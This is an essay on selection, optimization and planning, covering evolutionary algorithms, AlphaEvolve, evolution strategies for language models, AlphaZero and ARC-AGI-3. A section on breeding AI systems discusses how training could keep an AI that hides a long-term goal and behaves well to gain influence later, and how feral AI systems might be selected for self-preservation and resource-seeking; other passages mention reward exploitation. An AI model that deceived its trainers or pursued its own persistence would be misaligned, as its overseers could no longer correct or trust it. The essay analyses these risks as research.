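A genetic link between the lengths of the front and back legs can evolve without any foresight. While selection favors longer legs in both pairs, a mutation that links the genes for both pairs can spread because it lengthens them all immediately. The link remains when conditions change, so later mutations alter all four legs together. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a general pattern, in which traits that selection repeatedly favors together become connected and then tend to vary together.

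Such a record can be useful in new situations. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, simulated the evolution of logic circuits and RNA molecules while changing the goal from time to time. When the goals combined the same smaller tasks in different ways, the populations adapted rapidly to new combinations.

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) found that evolution generalizes from past environments only under some conditions. They simulated networks of genes that produce insect-like bodies, with features such as wings and antennae present or absent. Selection favored three body plans in turn from a family of eight, and the researchers then checked which plans the evolved networks tended to produce. Some networks memorized the three favored plans, depending on how often the favored plan had changed. When the environment was noisy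 or connections between genes reduced fitness, networks also tended to produce other plans from the family.

Engineers call the first result over-fitting, in which a program learns its training examples too exactly to cope with new ones, and they prevent it with noise and a penalty on complexity. The same remedies work in simulated evolution, which is good evidence that the comparison with learning is more than a metaphor. This also qualifies the view that selection cannot use in one domain what it found in another. Selection can reuse parts and connections in a new problem if the problem shares its structure with old ones, but a network that evolved to combine wings and antennae has gained nothing that would help with an unrelated problem such as digesting citrate.

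### Foresight or a record

The Max Planck Society's press release about the *P. fluorescens* experiment, *Adaptation with foresight*, presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution lacks foresight. But in the paper, the researchers call natural selection a blind process and write only that mutation "appears to anticipate" change. Watson also denies that evolution's cleverness lies in thinking ahead.

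The repeats are better described as a record of recurring past changes. They became established only after dozens of switches, and they speed up a mutation that the lineage had needed repeatedly. They do not indicate when the next change will come. Cells switch at random, and those that switch too early are at a disadvantage. If the researchers had started requiring a third form, the repeats would not have produced it.

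Human foresight also depends on experience. A farmer who stores grain for the winter relies on a record of past winters, and Kouvaris and colleagues point out that learning systems make useful predictions without seeing into the future either. Selection and planning therefore differ in how they use the past, not in whether they rely on it. A farmer can compare storing the grain with selling it before doing either, and can prepare for a flood that engineers predict from a new crack in a dam. In the bacteria, both ways of repairing the gene arose without any such comparison, and most lineages died out because they had the wrong one.

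A record in DNA can also disappear when it isn't needed. Some microbes have a system that copies a template into a target gene and makes frequent errors wherever the template has the letter A, which creates many variants of that gene. *Evolutionary Advantage of Diversity-Generating Retroelements in Switching Environments* (2026) models this system. In the model, the template gradually loses its As if the environment is stable or changes too slowly, and the system stops working. A planner that expected the changes to return could maintain the system even while it wasn't needed, but selection preserves it only if changes come often enough or if the microbes have some way to switch it off and on again.

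## Evolutionary algorithms with a written objective

In the *P. fluorescens* experiment, people decided which form of the bacterium had to appear next, but the tubes contained no statement of that requirement. In an evolutionary algorithm, a programmer writes the requirement into the code that selects which candidates survive. Engineers use these algorithms to search for designs that they can score but can't calculate directly. A genetic algorithm, the kind closest to biology, represents each candidate as a string of symbols and produces new candidates by recombination and mutation.

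Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kilograms and has put a value on each of six items.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5 | 10 |
| Stove | 3 | 6 |
| Rope | 4 | 5 |
| Food | 2 | 7 |
| Camera | 1 | 2 |
| Book | 2 | 1 |

Six digits can describe any packing, one for each item in the order of the table, with 1 for an item the hiker takes and 0 for one left at home. For example, 100011 means the hiker takes the tent, the camera and the book. The programmer first writes the objective function, which adds up the values of the packed items but returns zero if they weigh more than 10 kilograms. The algorithm then goes through four steps.

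1. It draws a random population, for example 100011 (which scores 13), 011100 (18), 111000 (0, because it weighs 12 kilograms) and 010010 (8). The average is 9.75.
2. It picks parents with probabilities proportional to their scores. In each draw 011100 has a 46 percent chance and 111000 has none. Suppose it pairs 011100 with 100011 and then with 010010.
3. It cuts each pair of parents after the third digit and swaps the ends. The first pair produces 100100 (17) and 011011 (14), and the second produces 011010 (13) and 010100 (13).
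4. It flips each digit with a small probability. Suppose this adds the stove to 100100, making 110100. The tent, stove and food weigh exactly 10 kilograms and score 23.

The average is now 15.75, and 23 is the highest score of all 64 possible packings. The algorithm would normally repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. With six items a computer could check every packing, but 100 items would have about 10³⁰ possible packings.

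Otwinowski and LaMont (2019) point out in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* that picking parents in proportion to their scores is the same rule as natural selection in population genetics. This rule is also wasteful, because chance eliminates most good candidates while they are rare. Many programmers therefore rank the candidates and discard those below a threshold.

Recombination can also destroy the best candidate, much as mating broke up the imaginary fungus's matched gene pairs. Crossing 110100 with 011011, for example, produces one overweight packing and one that scores 18. Programmers often prevent this by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation. The best score is then a Lyapunov function, but only because this added rule keeps it from ever falling.

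A written objective does not give the algorithm foresight. The packing 100111 (tent, food, camera and book) scores 20, and changing any single digit lowers its score. A hiker would see that leaving the camera and book behind makes room for the stove. The algorithm finds this improvement only if it happens to make all three changes together, or if a lower-scoring packing survives long enough to gain the stove. Unlike Lenski's flasks, the algorithm has a written objective that the programmer can edit. If the programmer changes the limit from 10 to 8, the same population starts to evolve toward a tent, food and a camera.

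### Language models as the source of mutations

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name in which language models make the changes instead. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores candidate programs. AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs found so far into a prompt, and two of Google's Gemini models, one fast and one more powerful, propose new versions. The evaluator runs and scores these, and AlphaEvolve stores them in a database from which it selects programs for later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the evaluator the "fitness function" and describes the language model as the component that introduces variation.

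According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's model reads the best current program, works out how its parts function, and proposes changes. It can therefore change several parts at once because it predicts that they will work together, as Yudkowsky's programmer could and natural selection could not. AlphaEvolve is still a selection process, since programs survive according to their scores, but the variants now come from a model that can reason.

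AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of single numbers, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix consists of four 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications instead of the ordinary 64. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The reduction grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. Two 4,096×4,096 matrices have six such levels, and multiplying them takes about 12 percent fewer multiplications with the new method than with Strassen's.

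AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for matrix multiplication methods by gradient descent. It took 15 mutations to improve the program's search procedure, starting values and measure of error, and the improved program then found the 48-step method. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that works in any number system where you can divide by two, but doesn't claim that it runs faster in practice.

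Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and improved on it in 20 percent. The system also evolved a program for scheduling work in data centers, which recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. One selection process can handle such different problems largely because the language models supply knowledge of many subjects to each search, though each problem still needs its own evaluator.

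By 2026 the method had spread. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips, and that in two days the system found rules for managing a computer's short-term memory of a kind that had previously taken people months to find. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026) describes a method that evolves the coding agents along with the code they write.

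Circle packing has become a standard test for these systems. The task is to fit a fixed number of circles into a square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Cognizant's *How a Self-Improving AI Agent Broke a Decade-Old Math Record* (2026) describes an agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that repeatedly rewrote its own solver. For 27 circles, it raised the record sum from 2.68535 to 2.68598. The gain is only 0.023 percent, but the old record had stood since 2011, and anyone can check the new arrangement in seconds.

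### What these systems actually improve

One cannot tell from a high score how much of the gain came from new ideas. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded four systems working on mathematical and programming tasks, in 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The language models mostly adjusted numbers in existing programs. They changed a program's structure less often, but those changes were more likely to raise the score.

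The researchers then took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical tasks and used a standard tuning method to adjust their numbers, with only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the final best score of the whole run. Much of the later evolution on these tasks therefore achieved no more than a simpler method could.

The systems also repeat themselves. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines a model added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five rounds earlier. A programmer who remembered deleting a line would have a reason not to try it again. The models can reason about the current program, but they often lack a record of what the search has already discarded. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the models that record.

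A further problem is that selection raises the written score whether or not it measures what people want. If the hiker's list had left out water, the algorithm would have optimized the packing without including any. In the programming contests, hidden tests decided the real result. On one problem, a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had risen. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions.

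### Whether the objective must be written down

The genetic algorithm and AlphaEvolve both fit the definition of an optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on how a system works inside rather than on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. The optimizer was the person who designed it. Likewise, training optimizes a network that classifies images, but the network may do no search of its own.

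Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer too, with inclusive fitness as a first approximation to its objective. In a footnote, they call this an evocative analogy that they don't expect to hold up under intense scrutiny. The writer who cited the lizards' cycles to argue against a fixed target also argued that evolution doesn't meet the definition of an optimizer, because nothing in nature contains a representation of fitness.

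A respondent questioned why the representation should matter, and gave the example of a program that repeats one line:

new *y* = *y* × (1.5 − *x* × *y*² ÷ 2).

If *x* is 4 and *y* starts at 0.3, running the line repeatedly produces 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998, approaching 0.5, which is one divided by the square root of 4. The line performs Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations, and it minimizes the difference between *x* and 1/*y*², but the program never calculates that difference. One could similarly imagine a chip that made exactly the same changes to a language model as ordinary training does without ever calculating the model's error. The trained model would be identical, so the respondent saw no reason to call only one of these processes an optimizer.

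The respondent suspected that the requirement was meant to exclude objectives that people fit afterwards, and Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has an objective of that kind. The respondent proposed a looser test, under which an objective counts if someone can deduce it fairly directly from the mechanism, without simulating the whole process. The first writer agreed that the definition needed changing but pointed out that a programmer can find and change the rule for checkmate in a chess program, and that nature has no such rule.

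The looser test seems better. By that test, the microbes that compete for one food have an objective, but the lizards do not.

Like the program that learned rock-paper-scissors, other systems with a written objective can keep returning to earlier behavior. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Each has a written objective, but the first may settle on one image that the second misclassifies as real, switch to another when the second learns to reject it, and eventually return to the original image. Human feedback could have the same effect. If people preferred light prose after reading technical prose, and technical prose after reading light prose, a model trained on their ratings could alternate between the two forever.

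### Selection and gradient descent

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. The program calculates how fast the network's error (its "loss") changes with each of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The online essay *Optimisation* counts gradient descent as a selective process, but its readers disagreed about that classification. One objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replied that it can be seen as choosing among all the small steps available.

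Under some conditions the resemblance is exact. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) considered a program that mutates a single network by adding a small random number, with standard deviation *σ*, to every weight. The program keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by Δ*U*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*β*Δ*U*), where a larger *β* means stricter selection.

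Take one weight, and let the loss rise with a slope of *g*. Mutations are equally likely in both directions, and all the downhill ones survive. An uphill mutation of size *ε* raises the loss by *gε*, so when mutations are small the program rejects it with a probability of about *βgε*. Averaging over all mutations gives

average change in the weight = −(*βσ*² ÷ 2) × *g*.

This is gradient descent with a step size of *βσ*²/2, although the program never calculates a slope. With *σ* = 0.01, *β* = 10 and a slope of 2, each mutation moves the weight downhill by 0.001 on average, while random noise moves it by about 0.01. The noise hides the trend at first, but it partly cancels over many mutations. If the slope stayed the same, the weight would move about 10 downhill after 10,000 mutations, with a random error of about 1.

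The correspondence is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small mutations. Whitelam and colleagues add that it does not hold for more complicated schemes, such as those in which mutations change the network's structure or members of a population exchange information.

Otwinowski and LaMont analyze a large population in which each type's fitness is fixed. If a trait follows a bell curve, selection changes its mean as follows:

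change in mean = slope of fitness ÷ [1 ÷ (*tV*) + curvature of fitness],

where *V* is the trait's initial variance and *t* measures how long selection has acted. Suppose the mean is 7, the best value is 10, the variance is 4, the slope is 1.5 and the curvature is 0.5. The mean has moved by 2 when *t* is 1 and by 2.86 when *t* is 10, and it approaches 3, the slope divided by the curvature. That is one step of Newton's method. The population takes it without calculating a slope or a curvature, just as the respondent's line of code minimized a difference it never calculated. The result depends on having enough variants, because selection uses them up and adds none. It also requires a fixed fitness for each type, so it doesn't apply to the lizards.

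Even where their average paths agree, the two methods use different information. Gradient descent estimates each weight's separate contribution to the error, so it can adjust billions of weights at once. Selection gives each candidate one score, so a harmful mutation can spread because it shares a candidate with a useful one. But selection needs only that score, so it can be used on changes for which no slope can be calculated, such as deleting a line from a computer program and running it to see whether it does better.

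### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used selection to tune language models with billions of weights. In each round, they added random noise to every weight in only 30 copies of a model and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's weights toward those of the copies that scored above average and away from those of the copies that scored below. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for far smaller models. Researchers had long assumed that selection could not tune billions of weights, because a single score gives so little information about any one of them.

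One test used number puzzles, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.) An evolution strategy raised the score of a model with 7 billion weights from 31 percent correct to 67 percent. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning, which vary the model's answers and then adjust its weights by gradient descent, raised it to about 55 percent. Reinforcement learning has to work out which words in a long answer contributed to the result. An evolution strategy avoids this problem because it changes the whole model and scores the whole answer.

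Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. With GRPO, one of the reinforcement learning methods, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers added a penalty for straying from its original behavior. With the evolution strategy, the model did not do this, even without the penalty. The researchers suggest that the evolution strategy favors models when similar models also score well, and that this is unlikely to be true of a model exploiting a loophole.

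Later studies found that the evolution strategy had a smaller advantage over GRPO and could weaken a model's other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), the two methods scored within three or four percentage points of each other. The difference from the earlier results may come from how each team set up GRPO. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) used each method to train a model with 4 billion weights on four tasks in turn. Both methods did well on the tasks, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent under the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 percent under GRPO.

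The evolution strategy had also moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most changes to the weights make no difference to the task, so nothing opposes them and they accumulate, like mutations that spread through a population by chance because they don't affect fitness. The formula for the distance is

distance² = (step size)² × number of weights × rounds ÷ copies.

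With a step size of 0.00075, 4 billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400. The researchers measured 87.3 and 173.0, so nearly all the movement was drift. The drift did not harm performance on the task that determined the scores, but it did harm the model's other abilities.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces EGGROLL, which makes the method more efficient by building the noise from much smaller sets of random numbers. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved that EGGROLL still follows the gradient exactly on average if the objective is quadratic, meaning that the objective's slope changes at a constant rate. They also developed a version that outperformed EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests, on models with up to 14 billion weights.

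### Breeding AI systems

Both kinds of training strengthen whatever leads to high-scoring behavior. In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, used this idea to predict what motivations AI systems will develop. In their "behavioral selection model", a pattern of thought inside an AI gains influence if the behavior it produces causes training to reinforce that pattern. An AI would do well in training if it aimed for high scores, if it had an unrelated long-term goal and behaved well to gain influence later, or if it had a mix of drives that happened to produce the right behavior.

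Selection on behavior cannot favor one of these AIs over another while they behave alike, just as the first day's selection could not favor either way of repairing the gene in *P. fluorescens*. Predicting an AI's motivation therefore also requires knowing which motivations training is likely to produce in the first place.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, ask whether selection will make AI systems selfish. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will, because AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions for natural selection, which require only heritable differences in survival and reproduction. Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions and has produced many meek, obedient animals. The conditions do not specify what does the selecting, but Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind.

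Boudry and Friederich draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest Darwinian cases, variation is undirected and mostly small, and traits pass from parents to offspring along separate branches. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes, copy ideas from their competitors, and choose which systems to release. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which people control an animal's reproduction. By that standard, AlphaEvolve's programs are domesticated too, since a person writes the evaluator and decides which programs to use.

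They stress that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also get traits they did not intend, such as the cannibalism among Wade's flour beetles.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it could also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish. For natural selection to be the cause, they argue, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. But the behavioral selection model doesn't require this build-up. Training could produce an AI with an unwanted long-term goal and then keep it because it behaved well. Boudry and Friederich accept that such deception could be catastrophic and deny only that it would be Darwinian. Their argument therefore counts against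 dangerous AI arising through gradual natural selection, but doesn't rule out training producing a deceptive AI in this way.

They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could favor self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, as it does in wild animals. But they think sufficiently intelligent systems might plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind even without people. Another writer on AI risk doubts that planning could end blind selection, because whatever such a system intended, any part of its code or hardware whose effects helped it persist or get copied would still tend to become more common.

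## Chess programs and AI agents that plan

A selection process tests a variant by producing it, whereas a chess program can try a move on an internal copy of the board, compute the opponent's possible replies, and undo the move.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a queen on b3, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on c5, a rook on e8 and pawns on b7, g7 and h7. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so White has 15 points and Black 17. It is White's turn, and White has 32 legal moves. The table gives scores for three of these moves from White's side, counting checkmate as 1,000.

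| White's move | Score at once | After Black's best reply | After White's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes the pawn on b7 | −1 | −1,000 | – |
| Pawn to g3 | −2 | −5 | −4 |
| Queen to g8 | −2 | −11 | +1,000 |

A hill-climbing program chooses the move with the best immediate score. The only capture available is a pawn, so the program takes it. Black's rook then moves to e1 and gives checkmate, because White's own pawns block the king's escape.

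A program that searches three moves ahead (White's, Black's and White's again) works backward from the end of each line, assuming that White will choose the highest score available and Black the lowest. When the queen moves to g8 and gives check, the king can't capture it because the knight protects it, so the rook has to. The rook now stands on the only square the king could have used, and the knight moves to f7, giving checkmate. A search of only two moves would avoid the pawn but would also reject the queen move, because it would stop after the rook's capture, where the score is −11.

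A large bacterial population can also cross a small fitness valley, but the higher fitness on the other side doesn't cause the crossing, whereas the chess program gives up its queen because of the moves that follow. If Black's h-pawn had already advanced and given the king an escape square, the same search would keep the queen.

### How AlphaZero searches

With about 30 legal moves a turn, three moves make 27,000 possible sequences and ten make about 590 trillion. A program therefore has to choose which sequences to examine. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to guide this choice. For each position, the network produces a probability for each move, reflecting how promising it looks, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search then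 repeats a short loop.

1. It starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree, each time taking the move with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus for moves it has examined little.
2. When it reaches a position it has not examined, the network estimates that position's value.
3. It adds the estimate to the average of every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

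After a set number of rounds, 800 during training, it plays a move, favoring those it has visited most. The bonus is

bonus = *c* × move's probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move),

where *c* sets how much the program explores. Let *c* be 1, and suppose the search has visited White's position 16 times. The network gave the pawn capture a probability of 0.5. After nine visits, most of which ran into the checkmate, the capture's average value is −0.8. Its bonus is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 10, or 0.2, for a total of −0.6. The queen move had a probability of only 0.05 and after one visit has a value of −0.5. Its bonus is 0.05 × 4 ÷ 2, or 0.1, for a total of −0.4. The next round therefore goes to the queen move, although the network thought little of it. Once a round reaches the knight's checkmate, the move's average begins to climb and the search returns to it more and more often.

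After each game that AlphaZero plays against itself, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's visit counts and its values closer to the actual result. The better estimates then improve the next search. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, at the time one of the strongest conventional programs, and won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

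The ratings of its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, show roughly how much the search contributes. The full program had a rating of 5,185. The same network without search, playing the move it found most probable, had a rating of 3,055. By the usual rating formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program.

AlphaZero has a written objective, and it accepts losses now for gains later. But Silver and colleagues supplied the rules of chess, shogi and Go and trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the Go network gained nothing from what the chess network had learned.

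### Looking ahead without a search program

A network can also learn to look ahead without a built-in search. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. They chose puzzles like the queen sacrifice, where the first move works only because of a later one. They altered each position slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, then copied the network's internal activity from the altered position into the original, one square at a time.

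Copying the activity on most squares made little difference, but copying it on the square where the third move would land often had a large effect on the network's choice of first move. In the queen sacrifice, that square would be f7, which is empty when White has to choose. The researchers also trained a simple probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, and it identified the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. They had selected puzzles that the network could solve and that had one clear line of play, so the result is evidence of look-ahead in such positions, not of a full tree search.

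Language models write one word at a time, but at least one can plan ahead. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit", and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". The intended ending was therefore influencing the words before it.

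Gradient descent does not look ahead, but it produced both of these networks. One reader of *Optimisation* suggested that when a system faces situations too varied for stored responses to cover, the easiest thing for selection to produce may be a system that predicts. Chess positions and half-written couplets are both this varied.

### From one game to unfamiliar ones

Yudkowsky explains why he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" by comparing bees and beavers with humans. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can build the other's structure. A person who has watched both can build a dam and strengthen it with a honeycomb pattern. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess, but Kasparov could have stopped it by knocking the computer off the table, which the program could not have modeled or prevented.

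*[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, which dates the definition to October 2008, notes that one can judge efficiency by the resources a system uses or by the optimization that went into it beforehand. AlphaZero looks efficient if we count the positions it examines per move, but much less so if we count its 44 million practice games.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation developed a test called ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system handles a situation it hasn't practiced, and describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The developers considered two games probably too alike if a single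 program could solve both and be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined.

People can solve all of the games, but random play can't, because the developers required every level after the first to remain unsolved after up to a million random steps. A selection process that kept each improvement would do little better. The games don't reward progress within a level, so the process would have nothing to keep until it finished the level.

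According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), ARC-AGI-3 scores only completed levels, gives later levels more weight, and lowers the score when a player uses more actions than the human baseline. Reasoning and running its own programs don't count as actions, because they don't change the game. ARC-AGI-3 therefore rewards a system for testing actions in a model of the game before taking them in the game itself.

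The top AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51 percent in March 2026 and 7.78 percent in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the next large jump, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports another in September. The November figures come from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from the same newsletter.

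| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from whether the model could keep its earlier reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's kept it and summarized older material. A person who forgot their plan after each chess move would also play badly. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the harness, the software surrounding the model. That seems too strong, because the adapted setup preserved the model's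 own reasoning and the model still had to work out the rules of each game. François Chollet, who designed the test, accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not software built specifically for the benchmark.

GPT-6 Astra's way of playing is better evidence of planning than its score. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its actions. On 96 percent of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. On the standard setup, the model scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at maximum effort. Maximum effort cost less because the model made fewer moves and so had to be called fewer times.

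Zeng and colleagues made this kind of modeling explicit. Their software, Schema, has a language model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 played first, and Fable 5 made a second attempt at any game with a score below 80. Together they scored 99 percent on the public games without any change to their weights.

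High scores on one family of games don't show how far the ability extends. Before ARC-AGI-3's release, its developers had concluded that companies had in effect trained on its predecessors, perhaps by generating large numbers of similar puzzles. One model used the earlier tests' numbering of colors, which its prompt had not mentioned. The Decoder raises the same possibility for Opus 5, the first Claude model developed after the new format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated one game's hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on another game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes Astra's symbolic models of the games as a real advance but calls their robustness the key unanswered question.

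Other evidence comes from tasks unlike grid puzzles. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and quotes Anthropic's finding that it controls physical robots better than earlier Claude models, including on tasks it was never trained to do. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Neither a bee's skill at building hives nor AlphaZero's skill at chess carries over to other tasks in this way. By the end of 2026, the best language models therefore had both properties of a strategic general optimizer to a considerable degree, although it is uncertain how evenly they can apply them across domains.

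### Planning as selection among imagined options

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, objects to using "optimizer" for two kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process can generate any of the candidates, evaluate each one, and try again, and only the final choice matters. A controller gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, follows a single path, each correction affects where it can go next, and the alternative paths are only hypothetical. Demski also counts thermostats and plants as controllers, and he counts natural selection as a form of selection.

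A chess program is both a selector and a controller. It acts as a controller in the game, since it can't take back a move it has played, but it chooses each move by selection, comparing many candidates on its internal board. Demski observes that using selection this way is the best way anyone knows to build a powerful controller, and that we can then measure the program's success both in its search and in the actual game. The search may find the best move according to the program's model, and the program may still lose the game if the model is wrong.

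By Demski's criteria, the search inside a chess program is a purer example of selection than natural selection is. The program returns its internal board to the same position after each line it searches, so trying one move does not change how good another is. In evolution, by contrast, the spread of orange-throated males among side-blotched lizards changes the fitness of blue-throated males. A failed line in the chess search also wastes only computing time. Demski considers defining selection as "offline" optimization, where only the end result matters, but finds that evolution is a counterexample because it seems more like a process that has to cope with events as they happen. The essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analyzing a system, and that some systems, such as game-playing programs, are best understood using both.

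Raymond Douglas makes a different distinction in *Optimisation*. A system may reach an outcome because predictions guide its behavior, or because a process selected behavior that reaches it. A hacker breaking into a secure computer is an example of the first, and bacteria becoming resistant to an antibiotic are an example of the second. Douglas argues that a system guided by predictions keeps finding ways to its goal as conditions change, within the limits of its model of the world, while selected behavior tends to fail in circumstances unlike those that shaped it. Douglas lists AlphaZero as a "weird mix" of the two.

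One of the essay's readers asked whether prediction is just internal selection, since a planner considers several possibilities and keeps the best. This is clearly true of a chess program, which generates sequences of moves, scores them and discards the worse ones. Another reader answered that a predictive system differs in containing beliefs about the outside world, and that it can use selection as one of its parts.

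That reply seems right, and it moves the contrast from how a system chooses to where it tests its options. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* similarly distinguishes processes that select by the actual consequences of particular histories from those that model the expected consequences of many possible histories. A planner can reject the pawn capture without first playing it and losing the game. Prediction doesn't require selection either. Demski notes that a guided missile could use a simple model of its target and calculate its course from a formula, without comparing alternatives.

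The objection does weaken Douglas's claim about generalization, because training produced much of the model that AlphaZero plans with. If the rules of chess changed so that stalemate, normally a draw, counted as a win for the side that causes it, the program would adapt only partly at first. With the new rule in its code, the tree search would immediately aim for any stalemate within reach. The network's estimates of more distant positions would still reflect the old rule until further training corrected them.

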